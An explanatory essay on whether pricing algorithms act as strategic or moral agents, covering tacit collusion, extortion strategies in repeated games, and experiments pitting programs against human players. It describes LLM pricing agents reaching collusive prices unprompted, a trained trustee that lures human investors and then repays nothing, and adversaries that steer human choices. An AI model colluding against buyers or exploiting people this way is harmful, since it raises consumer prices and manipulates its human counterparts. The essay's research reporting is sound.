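# Can a machine-learned pricing algorithm be a strategic or moral agent in games with humans?

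## What is in dispute when a pricing algorithm plays against a person?

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a firm's prices, usually in response to rivals' prices. Such programs are common in online retail. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) cite a 2017 European Commission report in which most online firms tracked competitors' prices and two-thirds of those firms used pricing software. But adoption rarely covers a whole market. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) point out that some sellers still price by hand because they distrust the tools or because regulators disapprove of them. A program may well compete with a person, then.

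When prices in such a market climb, people say the program "cooperated", "punished" a price cut or "extorted" its rival, verbs they normally use for people. These verbs might describe something about the program, or only the pattern of profits it produces. The answer matters for assigning blame, because buyers pay the higher prices.

### A market with two sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 40 students each sat alone in a small room and played 600 rounds against a computer program. In every round, the student and the program each chose how much of an identical product to supply. The students knew that they faced a fixed program and could not communicate with anyone. Their screens showed both sides' quantities and profits for the last ten rounds.

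*From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) is the source of the game. All its players were people, and they were not told the profit formula. They had to work out which choices were profitable from past choices and profits alone.

The formula is short. If one seller supplies *x* and the other *y*, the price is 120/(*x*+*y*). Each unit costs 10 to make, and each firm receives an extra 10 per round whatever happens, so the first seller's profit is

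10 + (120/(*x*+*y*) − 10) · *x*.

Buyers therefore always spend 120 in total. Supplying more raises the two firms' combined costs but not their combined revenue, so together they do best by supplying the minimum the rules allow, 0.1 each. The price is then 600, and buyers get 0.2 units for their 120. Each firm takes in 60, less its costs. Economists call this outcome the joint-profit maximum, and a monopolist who owned both firms would choose it.

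If both firms supply 3, the price is 20, each firm earns 40, and the buyers spend their 120 on 6 units. This outcome is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Friedman and colleagues derive the most profitable reply to a rival who supplies *y* as 2√(3*y*) − *y*, which equals 3 when *y* is 3. The equilibrium serves as the competitive benchmark, and any price above 20 counts as supracompetitive. This benchmark is fairly mild, since if both firms supplied 6, the price would fall to the unit cost of 10 and each would earn only the extra 10.

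Restraint is hard to keep up because each seller has a reason to break it. If a rival supplies 0.1, a seller's best reply under the formula is to supply about 1.0. The price then drops from 600 to about 110, but the seller who raised supply earns about 109 for that round instead of 69, while the rival earns about 20.

Real sellers mostly post prices and let customers decide how much to buy. Choosing a quantity stands in for setting a price, with holding back supply corresponding to a high price and raising supply to a price cut. Zhou and colleagues call the quantity game (Cournot competition) the "dual" of the price game (Bertrand competition), but the two divide profits differently. In the price game of Hillenbrand and colleagues, the cheaper seller makes the whole sale, whereas in the quantity game both sell at a common price and even the seller who loses out keeps a little profit. Sellers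 in a real web shop are therefore still tempted to undercut each other, but the figures above don't carry over to them.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played many times

Suppose for a moment that each seller can supply only 0.1 or 3. The profits, with the row seller's first, are roughly these:

| | Rival supplies 0.1 | Rival supplies 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller supplies 0.1** | 69, 69 | 13, 96 |
| **Seller supplies 3** | 96, 13 | 40, 40 |

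This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the payoff ranking T > R > P > S. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) for joint cooperation, P (punishment) for joint defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating alone. Here those payoffs are 96, 69, 40 and 13. Each seller does better by supplying 3 whatever the rival does, but if both do so, they get 40 each instead of the 69 each they would get by cooperating.

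When the sellers can choose from the full range of quantities, the game fits the dilemma a little less closely. Supplying 3 is no longer always the best choice, because supplying 1.0 does better against a rival supplying 0.1. Both sellers supplying 3 is still the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, so the game is what the encyclopedia calls an equilibrium dilemma rather than a dominance dilemma. "Cooperation" here means cooperation between the sellers, which harms the buyers, who are not players in the game.

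Repeating the game changes the sellers' incentives, because each can reward or punish the other's previous move. A seller who jumps from 0.1 to 1.0 gains about 40 in that round. If the rival then supplies 3, the seller who jumped can earn at most 40 a round, 29 less than before, and after two such rounds has lost more than the jump gained. Sellers who foresee this each have a selfish reason to stay at 0.1, even if they never communicate.

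Economists call the result tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level through how each would react to the other, without communication or agreement. Competition law forbids explicit collusion, such as a cartel that meets in secret, but mostly leaves tacit collusion alone. According to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018), competitors collude tacitly when they coordinate without communicating "by recognising their mutual interdependence". Two managers can easily fit that description, but it is much less clear what would count as a program recognising anything.

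Even when people play, it is not entirely clear how far their behaviour reflects an understanding of the game. Friedman and colleagues let their human players run for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Within 50 rounds the players were competing fiercely, but after about 100 their quantities began to fall, and pairs went on to reach almost fully collusive levels. The evidence suggests that they never learned the best reply. Judging by statistical models of their behaviour, they seem to have followed two crude habits, matching the other side's quantity and continuing in whatever direction had last raised their own profit. Matching punishes a rival who expands and forgives one who cuts back, which the players did "intentionally or otherwise", as the abstract puts it. They did understand something, since cooperation weakened near the announced end, when punishment could no longer follow, but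 the quantities alone don't show how much.

### Three kinds of pricing algorithm

"The algorithm" can mean very different machinery, and the machinery bears on what one can sensibly say about it.

Most pricing software in online retail still runs on rules that somebody wrote or selected by hand. Hillenbrand and colleagues built a dashboard modelled on commercial "repricers". The seller picks a starting price, one instruction to follow after winning a sale and another to follow after losing one. Each instruction can be to keep the price, set a fixed one, adjust the seller's own last price by some amount, or match, exceed or undercut the rival's price. These options yield 67,068 distinct strategies. The program that played against Zhou's students also runs on a hand-written rule, with no machine learning. It is a single equation that takes the student's last quantity and returns a quantity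 meant to keep the program's gain over the equilibrium profit at a fixed multiple of the student's gain. Game theorists call this an extortion rule. The results are evidence of what a rule can do to people, but they leave open whether a learning program would ever arrive at such a rule.

A trained pricing algorithm learns its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into a price, by trial and error. Instead of writing that rule, the developer chooses a learning procedure and a reward, which is a number for the program to increase, usually profit. Much of the earlier research used a simple learning procedure called Q-learning. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more recent one in a simulated market where the programs observed only market prices and their own profits. Frick found that the programs could settle on collusive prices within 50,000 periods,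 which was fast for this research but more than eighty times as many rounds as Zhou's students played.

A prompted language model gets its instructions in ordinary prose. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which GPT-4 agents played 300 periods with an instruction to maximise long-run profit and a rolling record of recent history. Nobody trained these models specifically for pricing, yet *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports in its review of such experiments that they reach supracompetitive prices without being told to collude. Unlike Q-learning programs, they also respond strongly to wording. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a plain instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the Nash equilibrium, nearly down to cost.

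These kinds of algorithm can also be combined. Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models fill in the same dashboard that their human participants had used. Each model chose a pricing rule, and a few lines of code then set the prices. Models that work through intermediate reasoning before answering often chose tit-for-tat rules, which copy the rival's last move, and their markets ended up with higher prices than the human ones.

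### Strategy, intention and blame

Suppose that in the quantity game, the program and the person have both supplied 0.1 for a long time. The person tries 1.0 and collects 109. In the next round the program supplies 3, and the person, still at 1.0, gets only 30. Most onlookers would say that the program punished the person, and many would also call it an agent. Calling it an agent can involve three separate claims: that it responds strategically, that it acts on intentions, and that it can bear blame.

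A strategic agent is a system whose choices depend on how others would respond to them. The jump to 3 is not clear evidence of one, because it also raised the program's earnings immediately. Against a person supplying 1.0, a supply of 3 earns the program 70 in that round, while staying at 0.1 would have earned it 20. A program that computed only its best immediate reply would have supplied about 2.5, and an onlooker would have called that punishment as well. The two kinds of program behave differently only when the person goes back to 0.1. The short-sighted program then supplies 1.0 and earns 109, while a program whose choice depends on the person's likely reaction keeps its supply lower. Telling them apart requires knowing what each would do in situations that may not have occurred in the actual game.

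High prices do not settle whether a pricing algorithm is acting strategically. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a result by Collina, Arunachaleswaran and three other computer scientists about a seller who draws each price at random from fixed odds. Against a respectable type of learning algorithm, this seller can raise prices and keep them high without making any threats, since it never reacts to its rival. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, denies that such cases are collusion: "Collusion is a two-way thing," he told the magazine. Trained programs can differ from one training run to the next in whether they learn punishments strong enough to deter deviation. In 36% of Frick's simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In the rest, deviating was profitable,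 but the gain was typically tiny.

Sometimes there is real strategic reasoning, but someone other than the program does it. Zhou and colleagues worked out beforehand how greedy they could make their equation before a student would do better by alternating between low and high supply. During play, the program only solved the equation. Hillenbrand's participants likewise committed to a rule before the first round and could not change it afterwards, so they had finished their strategic thinking before the pricing began. In the theoretical model of Collina and colleagues, the AI agents are the strategists rather than the person. They play equilibrium strategies, while the human follows a simple heuristic that does about as well over time as the best single fixed price would have done. This modelling assumption proves nothing about real programs, but it is not unreasonable given what Friedman's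 players did.

A program that passes the test for strategy still might not intend anything. Acting on an intention means aiming at an outcome and doing something because it serves that aim. Evolutionary game theory does not require intentions. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, players with higher payoffs "reproduce" faster, so a retaliating strategy can spread through a population in which no one planned to deter anybody. Training by reward resembles this process closely enough that inferring an aim from the finished policy requires further argument.

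Language models make the question harder because they produce sentences that look like intentions. Some write, before setting a price, that a cut might start a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* reports that prices were significantly higher when Fish and colleagues inserted such warnings into a model's reasoning, which suggests that the text helps determine the price. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites earlier research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced its action, so it treats its own agents' written plans only as description.

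Blaming an algorithm requires still more, because only a moral agent, a being that can itself do wrong and be answerable for it, can be blamed. Most people would say that a dog that waits for its owner to leave the room before taking the roast wants the roast, and it may even be allowing for how the owner would react. Hardly anyone thinks the dog has wronged its owner in the way a thief would. A clever pricing program could lack whatever the dog lacks, perhaps a grasp of the reasons not to do such a thing. Blame also requires a wrong, and a seller who supplies little and charges a lot has not obviously committed one, even when buyers end up with 0.2 units instead of 6.

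Even if the program is not an agent, other parties may still be responsible for what it does. A firm may install a simple equation, with no aims or understanding, because it expects the equation to keep prices high. The firm's intentions are then as open to judgement as they would be if a manager set the price each morning. Responsibility is harder to judge when the firm asked only for profit and the high prices emerged in training. The OECD's roundtable listed the liability of the systems' creators, users and beneficiaries among its open questions.

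## How can an algorithm extort another player, and can it learn to?

Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can extort another, in the game-theoretic sense, using only four probabilities and a memory of one round. Each probability is the player's chance of cooperating after one of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Some choices of these probabilities force a straight-line relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson called such rules zero-determinant strategies because these choices make a determinant in their proof equal zero.

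An extortion rule is a zero-determinant strategy that enforces

user's average payoff − P = χ × (other player's average payoff − P),

where P is the payoff from joint defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. If a player's "gain" is whatever that player averages above P, the user's gain is always χ times the other's.

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out that the folk theorem, a much older result than Press and Dyson's from 2012, already implied many equilibria in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of which favour one player. An equilibrium depends on what both players do, but Press and Dyson found that one player can impose the ratio alone.

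### A rule that takes three-quarters of the gain

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had people play 60 rounds against programs that followed such rules. Joint cooperation paid each side 0.30 euro and joint defection 0.10. If only one side defected, it got 0.50 and the other got nothing. The most extortionate program cooperated with probability 0.692 after joint cooperation and 0.538 after it had defected against a cooperating human. It never cooperated in the round after the human defected.

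These numbers look arbitrary, but they enforce an extortion factor of 3, and one can check this without any determinants:

| Last round | Program's gain | Human's gain | Program's gain minus 3 × human's | Change in program's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.692 − 1 = −0.308 |
| Only the program cooperated | −0.10 | 0.40 | −1.30 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Only the human cooperated | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.538 − 0 = 0.538 |
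| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The last column shows the change from the program's last move to its probability of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because a cooperation rate between 0 and 1 cannot keep rising or falling for ever. Every entry in the last column is about 0.77 times the entry to its left, so the column to the left must also average zero. The program's average gain is therefore three times the human's, however the human plays.

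Suppose the human always cooperates. The program then cooperates with probability 0.692 after a round in which it cooperated and 0.538 after a round in which it defected. Its long-run share of cooperative rounds, *c*, therefore satisfies *c* = 0.692*c* + 0.538(1 − *c*), which gives about 64%. When the program cooperates, both players get 0.30. When it defects, it gets 0.50 and the human gets nothing. The human averages 0.19 and the program 0.37, so their gains are 0.09 and 0.27.

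A human who tosses a coin each round would average only 0.15, against 0.26 for the program, and one who never cooperates would end up with 0.10, as would the program. Cooperating every time is therefore the human's most profitable reply, and it also earns the program the most. The program then gets more than the 0.30 it would get if both players always cooperated. Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a rule that remembers only one round.

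However, the user can extort only so much. With the payoffs that theorists usually choose (5, 3, 1 and 0), an extortion factor of 3 gives the user at most about 3.73 a round and the other player 1.91. As the factor grows, the user's best payoff rises towards 4.33 while the other player's falls towards 1, which is what joint defection gives. At that limit, the other player has no reason to cooperate. A factor of exactly 1 can give tit-for-tat, the stock example of fair reciprocity. Hilbe and colleagues remark that extortion rules look rather inconspicuous because they are conditional cooperation with a slight bias in the user's favour. No single move reveals the rule and nobody makes a threat, so whether this is extortion in the moral sense needs a separate argument.

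### Which player needs a theory of mind?

Press and Dyson's best-known claim is that an "evolutionary" player gives in to extortion. Such a player adjusts his strategy to raise his own payoff and never considers the other player's payoff or strategy. In their simulations, he improved his score by small steps against an extortion rule with a factor of 5. In every run, the extorter ended up earning the maximum, 3.94 a round, while the evolutionary player earned 1.59.

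A player with a theory of mind, in their sense, believes that his opponent has a strategy of her own and can change it in response to what he does. Only this player can hope for better terms. He can refuse to cooperate, which costs both of them money, until she lowers her demand. The dilemma then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or rejects it at a cost to both.

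An extorter needs no mental powers to extort an evolutionary player. In Press and Dyson's words, she can "go to lunch leaving her fixed strategy mindlessly in place". She needs a theory of mind only if her victim has one, because she must then watch for refusals and decide whether to give way. The victim's insight is useful only if someone on the other side can still change the rule, because resisting a strategy that nobody will change is pointless.

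A seller who sees exactly what a fixed program is doing and refuses to cooperate only loses money, unless the firm behind the program reviews the results and might replace it. In that case the seller is playing an ultimatum game with the firm, and the program is the firm's offer. Successful extortion by a fixed rule is therefore no evidence that the program understands its victim. If anything, the rule is hard to resist because it cannot respond to resistance. Experiments with people fit this loosely. Many of Hilbe's participants, who did not know what they were playing against, held back cooperation, whereas *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion paid well in long games against people who knew that they faced a computer.

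Press and Dyson thought that two players who both knew about extortion and had a theory of mind would settle on cooperation, but a theory of mind may not be necessary for this. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) ran a tournament of 204 strategies and saw much the same behaviour in programs that an automated search had selected purely for high scores. These programs cooperated with strong opponents and extorted weak ones. This requires remembering more than one round, but the programs were still fairly simple.

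The plain extortion rules did badly in the same tournament. Three of them each beat their opponents in at least 85% of their matches but finished 200th, 201st and 202nd, because both players defected in about two-thirds of their rounds. Selection for payoff was enough to produce the successful programs' behaviour, and nobody had built in a representation of another player's thinking. One could still say that these programs had acquired something that functions as a theory of mind.

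### The market version, and the word "inevitable"

The program that Zhou and colleagues matched with their students carries the idea into the quantity game. Let *x* be the quantity the student supplied last round. The program picks the quantity *y* for which

program's profit − 40 = *k* × (student's profit − 40),

on the assumption that the student will supply *x* again. The 40 is each firm's profit at the Nash equilibrium, and *k* does the work of χ.

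If the relation holds, the student has the same incentive as a monopolist to restrict total supply. Buyers always spend 120 in total, so the firms' combined gain over the equilibrium is 60 − 10(*x* + *y*), and the student receives a fixed fraction of it, 1/(1 + *k*). Total supply rises whenever the student supplies more, so the student's best steady choice is the minimum, 0.1. With *k* at 1.296, as in the experiment, the program then supplies about 0.1135. The predicted profits are 65.2 for the student and 72.7 for the program, compared with 69 each from an even split at the joint-profit maximum. The price is about 562, compared with 600 at that maximum, so buyers gain little from the firms' unequal shares.

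When *k* is 1, the rule copies the student's last quantity, much as an extortion factor of 1 gives tit-for-tat. At 1.296 it still comes close to copying, responding to a supply of 1 with 1.11, 2 with 2.13, and 3 with 3. Friedman's human players imitated each other in much the same way, but without adding the small extra amount.

Zhou and colleagues' own analysis does not support their description of the resulting collusion as "inevitable". They reason that the human brings it about by maximising his or her own profit. But the program replies one round late, so a student can supply little, wait for the program to follow, and then sharply increase supply. If *k* were 3, alternating between 0.1 and 0.9 would earn the student 59.9 a round, compared with 54.3 for staying at 0.1. They set their limit on *k* by calculating that such two-step cycles give no advantage when *k* is below about 1.296.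 Yet they concede that a three-step cycle can beat the rule even when *k* is 1, and that they do not know what would guarantee collusion.

Against a pure copier, a student who repeats the cycle 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 averages 69.7 per round, slightly more than the 69 from steady collusion. The student earns 21 in the round at 0.1, because the program is still copying the earlier 0.9, then 97 and 91 in the next two rounds. The advantage is larger at the experiment's own setting of 1.296, where the student averages about 67.4 instead of 65.2. The program gets only 63.4, so a student who found this cycle would out-earn the program that was supposed to be extorting them.

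This could not happen against one of Press and Dyson's extortion rules, which enforce a relation between the average payoffs the two players actually receive, whatever the other player does. The market rule instead fixes a ratio between the profits that would result if the student stuck to one choice, so the ratio can fail when the student keeps switching.

The student's cycle would help buyers little, because the price swings between about 97 and 290, while the competitive price is 20. So "inevitable" is wrong about both the unequal split and the joint-profit maximum, but escaping the rule this way does not restore competition. Calling the outcome inevitable also means assuming that the student cares only about profit and finds the best reply. In the experiment, the median student did eventually get down to 0.1.

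### Speed, and high prices without threats

The three-step cycle works because the program reacts slowly. If the program could adjust its quantity as soon as the student did, while the student could move only once a round, the relation between the two profits would hold in every round. The student's best choice would then be 0.1 however large *k* was, so the firm could set *k* much higher. At a *k* of 3, the program would earn about 83 and the student 54.3, which is still more than the 40 the student would earn at the equilibrium.

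A shop whose software reprices every few minutes is in roughly this position when its rival changes prices by hand once a week. The shop's power comes from following a fixed rule and responding quickly. Its software must react before the rival can profit from a price cut, but it does not have to predict what the rival will do. The rival must also believe that the shop will keep the rule, since a rival who expects the shop to drop it next week has no reason to comply.

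In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) also start from the observation that deploying an algorithm commits a firm to it for at least a while. If the first seller in a market can commit to any program, it can install one that charges the monopoly price and punishes a rival who undercuts it. The paper examines what happens without such punishment. In its model, the first seller deploys a no-regret learning algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against that algorithm. As long as the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a sizeable fraction of monopoly revenue.

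This result underlies the earlier example of the seller with fixed odds. Suppose production costs nothing, the highest possible price is 1, and the cheaper seller makes the whole sale. The second seller sets its prices at random so that, for any *p* between 0.37 and 1, the chance of its price being above *p* is 0.37/*p*. In 37% of rounds it charges the full price of 1. The learner then earns the same average revenue, 0.37, at every price in that range, because a higher price wins proportionally fewer sales. If the second seller makes high prices very slightly more likely, the learner's best single price is just below 1, and training leads it there. The second seller wins the other 63% of rounds at various lower prices and also averages 0.37. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, whereas ordinary price competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

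That 0.74 matches the fraction of the monopoly price that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find in their numerical work, though the constants in their theorems are smaller. The model also assumes that buyers purchase the same amount at any price, which makes monopoly pricing unusually attractive.

In this market the second seller, who may be a person, sets the terms and the algorithm follows. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues say that this seller is "implicitly cooperating" with the learner and not "exploiting" it, because both benefit from the high prices. They base this distinction entirely on how the money is divided. Neither seller makes its behaviour conditional on the other's good conduct, as a player using an extortion rule would to get the larger share.

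### What training has produced

People devised all the extortion rules described so far, except the strategies in Knight's tournament that an automated search found. But training a program to increase its own payoff does not automatically lead to extortion. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) simulated pairs of learners in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other's by 2. Each learner repeatedly tried a small change to its strategy and kept it if its own payoff rose. When both learned this way, most pairs ended in mutual defection and only about 6% in mutual cooperation.

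A learner of this type takes the other's current strategy as given, so it isn't rewarded for a change that lowers its payoff now but would lead the other to behave differently later. McAvoy and colleagues then replaced one of the two with a learner that tried to raise the joint payoff and, when the payoffs diverged, to make them more equal. Most pairs ended up cooperating, although the other learner was as selfish as before. By cooperating conditionally, the new learner had made cooperation the selfish learner's best reply. It steered its opponent without extorting it, and it did so because the researchers had given it a different goal.

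In machine learning, training an agent to influence how another agent learns is called opponent shaping. Press and Dyson had already suggested that a player could do this with some zero-determinant strategies, which let the player set the opponent's average payoff anywhere between the payoffs for joint defection and joint cooperation. The player could reward some arbitrary feature of the opponent's last thousand moves and so guide the opponent's development.

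The clearest evidence that optimisation can produce extortion comes from the tournament of Knight and colleagues. They recorded how often each program cooperated after each of the four outcomes and measured how close these frequencies were to those of an extortion rule. Several top-scoring programs came close when they played weak opponents, although the search that produced them had selected only for score. All of the opponents were other programs.

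*Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, 2023) also demonstrates learned exploitation, in simulated markets. One seller, the "attacker", faces a rival whose prices are set by a Q-learning program that has finished learning. The attacker tries different prices to map how the rival responds to each combination, then computes the price sequence that earns it the most in the long run. Against two of the three Q-learning programs in the study, the attacker took all of the profit. Against the third, in a market where customers cared less about price, it earned 0.363 per round and the rival earned 0.229.

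A firm that loses all its profit will presumably switch its software off or retrain it. When Rocher and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of retraining and attack, overall profits slowly fell. They therefore gave the attacker another goal, to maximise the average of the two firms' profits. Both firms then earned equal, supracompetitive profits. Against the first program, for instance, each earned 0.300, whereas the greedy version of the attacker had taken 0.600 and left its rival nothing. The attacker used the same method in both cases, and one line in the objective, written by the researchers, determined whether it took its rival's profit or colluded with it.

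The rivals in that study were frozen programs, and a method that defeats a Q-learning program may not work well on a person. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gives a direct indication of this. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and a program called the "adversary" decided in advance which choices would earn a reward. It was trained to steer people towards one square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. An adversary trained for human behaviour got 157 people to pick the target square 70% of the time. An adversary trained on Q-learning programs achieved only 58% against a simulation of human choices.

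Their other experiment involving strategy, a trust game, comes closest to showing an algorithm that learns to exploit people. People played the investor, and a program played the trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units and can give any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount given, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their program against a simulated player, because training it directly on people would have taken far too many games. They first recorded 232 people playing against random repayments, then fitted a neural network to these records to predict a person's next investment from the history of play. They used a form of Q-learning to train two trustees against this network. One was rewarded for its own earnings, and the other for ending the game with as small a difference as possible between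 the two players' totals. Finally, they had the trained trustees play new people.

The earnings-maximising trustee, tested on 209 people, earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once investments had grown, and returned nothing in the last round. If an investor started cautiously, it returned as much as 75% in the early rounds to draw larger investments later. The equalising trustee, tested on 155 people, narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings. If an investor handed over 10 units, it returned about 30% of the tripled sum, which left each side with roughly 20. It also overpaid cautious investors at first, because someone who invests fewer than 5 units finishes the round ahead of the trustee even if the trustee returns nothing.

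Unlike Zhou's equation, these trustees give up money now because, in training, doing so led the simulated person to invest more later. Their neural network also keeps a running prediction of the person they are playing with, which an extortion rule does not need. But the greedy trustee's behaviour resembles a confidence trick more than extortion. An extortioner holds its gain at a fixed multiple of the other player's and makes that player choose between an unfair share and a costly refusal. The greedy trustee does neither, and profits because the investor does not anticipate what it will do at the end. Its advantage also depends on a short game against people who have not met the program before, whereas sellers in the same market meet every day.

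Two later papers, neither about prices, apply similar methods. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses the two-choice task and the trust game to probe the weaknesses of language models. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes an audit for detecting reward schedules that covertly steer people's choices.

No published study appears to show a trained pricing system extorting human sellers. Zhou and colleagues tested a hand-written rule with human sellers, Rocher and colleagues studied a learning attacker without human players, and Dezfouli and colleagues exploited people in a game that was not a market. Nothing in this work suggests that a trained system couldn't extort human sellers. The main practical obstacle is the number of games that training requires. Dezfouli and colleagues reduced this problem by using records of ordinary play to build a model that stood in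 for the human. A large online seller that logs its rivals' price changes may already have similar records. A model built from them would be least reliable when the program pushed a rival into situations that the logs did not cover, a weakness that Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

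## How do people respond to an algorithm that extorts or cooperates?

An extortion rule rewards its victim for cooperating, so a person who cares only about money should give in to it. Hilbe and colleagues tested whether people do by having 60 first-year biology students at two German universities each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. Joint cooperation again paid each player 0.30 euro. The students knew there would be many rounds but not how many, and the experimenters did not tell them whether their opponent was a computer or a person. They played in groups of six, separated by screens, so many may have assumed they were playing each other.

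Two of the programs were extortionate. The stronger one held its gain at three times the student's, and the milder one at one and a half times. The other two followed what game theorists call generous rules. A generous program starts by cooperating, never defects after a round in which both players cooperated, and sometimes cooperates even after the other player has defected. It also enforces a fixed ratio, but between the amounts by which the two players fall short of 0.30, and the program falls short by more. Full cooperation is the most profitable reply to all four programs.

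The extortionate programs earned more than every student they played, but less than the generous programs did. The strong and mild extortionate programs averaged 0.192 and 0.208 euro a round, while their generous counterparts averaged 0.237 and 0.235. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with an extortionate program and 68% with a generous one. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous one.

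Refusing reduced both sides' earnings. Judging by their pay, students who faced the stronger extortion program averaged about 0.13 a round. Constant cooperation would have earned them 0.19 and the program 0.37, so the average student gave up 0.06 a round and reduced the program's earnings by 0.18. Hilbe and colleagues call this costly punishment, in which a person gives up some earnings to make someone else lose more. In a questionnaire afterwards, more than half of the participants said a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

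The students may well have been punishing the extortionate programs, but a much simpler habit would produce most of the same figures. Overall, students cooperated 81% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. A player who followed only these two probabilities, without considering fairness or who was ahead, would cooperate in about 37% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones. The extortionate programs defect more often and never cooperate in the round after the other player defects, so the pair drifts into joint defection.

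The habit alone would lead students to defect in all of the last ten rounds in only about one game in twenty, but a third of them did, so some had evidently decided to defect. Even these students may have been bargaining rather than punishing, if they thought the opponent was a person.

### When people know that they face a program

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang and colleagues tested the two stronger programs on students at Zhejiang University in China, and extortion earned more than generosity. That result came from games of 500 rounds in which the students knew they faced a computer. Hilbe's students had played only 60 rounds and did not know. These two results alone don't show whether the Chinese students gave in because they had longer to learn or because they knew their opponent was a machine. The students, the country and the size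 of the payoffs also differed.

Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the combinations in between. They split 256 students into eight groups of 32, so that each program played both long and short games, with and without disclosure. The payoffs were the theorists' usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, in points that the experimenters converted to cash at the end. They told half the students that they would play "a fixed computer program" and the other half only that they would play a fixed opponent. The programs' earnings compared as follows:

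| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students told of a fixed opponent** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin |
| **Students told of a fixed computer program** | No significant difference | Extortion earned more |

Students cooperated less and less over 500 rounds against an undisclosed extortionate program, so extra time alone did not help it. With disclosure alone, it did only as well as the generous program. Students grew more cooperative only with both disclosure and extra time, cooperating in 56% of the first hundred rounds and 76% of the last hundred. Under these conditions, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than the 3 it would have earned if both players had always cooperated.

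In these long, disclosed games, students cooperated about as often with the extorter (68% of rounds) as with the generous program (65%). The extorter earned more because it gave less back for similar cooperation. Given the ratios the programs enforce, students would have averaged about 1.65 points against the extorter and 2.75 against the generous program.

The reason disclosure mattered is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine, and they found that students who knew about the program cooperated more often after it had defected. But students told that they were playing a "fixed computer program" could also infer that holding out would change nothing. The other students were told they had "a fixed opponent", but they might have taken this to mean only that they would keep the same opponent throughout. Adding a group of students who knew they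 were playing a human with a fixed strategy would help separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues name this comparison as an open question.

Some students did not cooperate more even after hundreds of rounds against a known program. They may have failed to find the best reply, or found it and refused to play it.

### An extortionate seller

Forty students at the same Chinese university played the quantity game against Zhou and colleagues' program. They also had full disclosure and a long game, which they knew would last 600 rounds, and their pay rose with their own profit. A student who played the Nash equilibrium throughout would have earned 17 yuan, and one who always supplied the minimum of 0.1 would have earned about 48. On average, students earned about 40.

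The students started out competing. In the first 50 rounds the median student supplied 2.01 units and the median price was about 29, not far above the equilibrium price of 20. The median price climbed to 436 in rounds 201 to 400 and to 558 in rounds 401 to 600. By then the median student was supplying the minimum and earning 64.8 a round, while the program earned 70.3. Both earned much more than the 40 each would have earned at equilibrium, at the buyers' expense.

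In the second half of the game, students supplied a mean of 0.92 units a round, over three times the median of 0.27, so some must have kept supplying a great deal. They might have resented the program's larger share, or they might never have worked out that supplying less would earn them more. Their quantities alone don't show which.

The study is a preprint, and it had no control group of students who played against a program that copied them without taking extra. This is a serious gap because, at the setting Zhou and colleagues used, their rule is very close to plain copying. The median student might have cut supply just as much against a program designed only to produce an equal split. The experiment shows that people will put up with a modest disadvantage, but it doesn't show that extortion caused them to collude.

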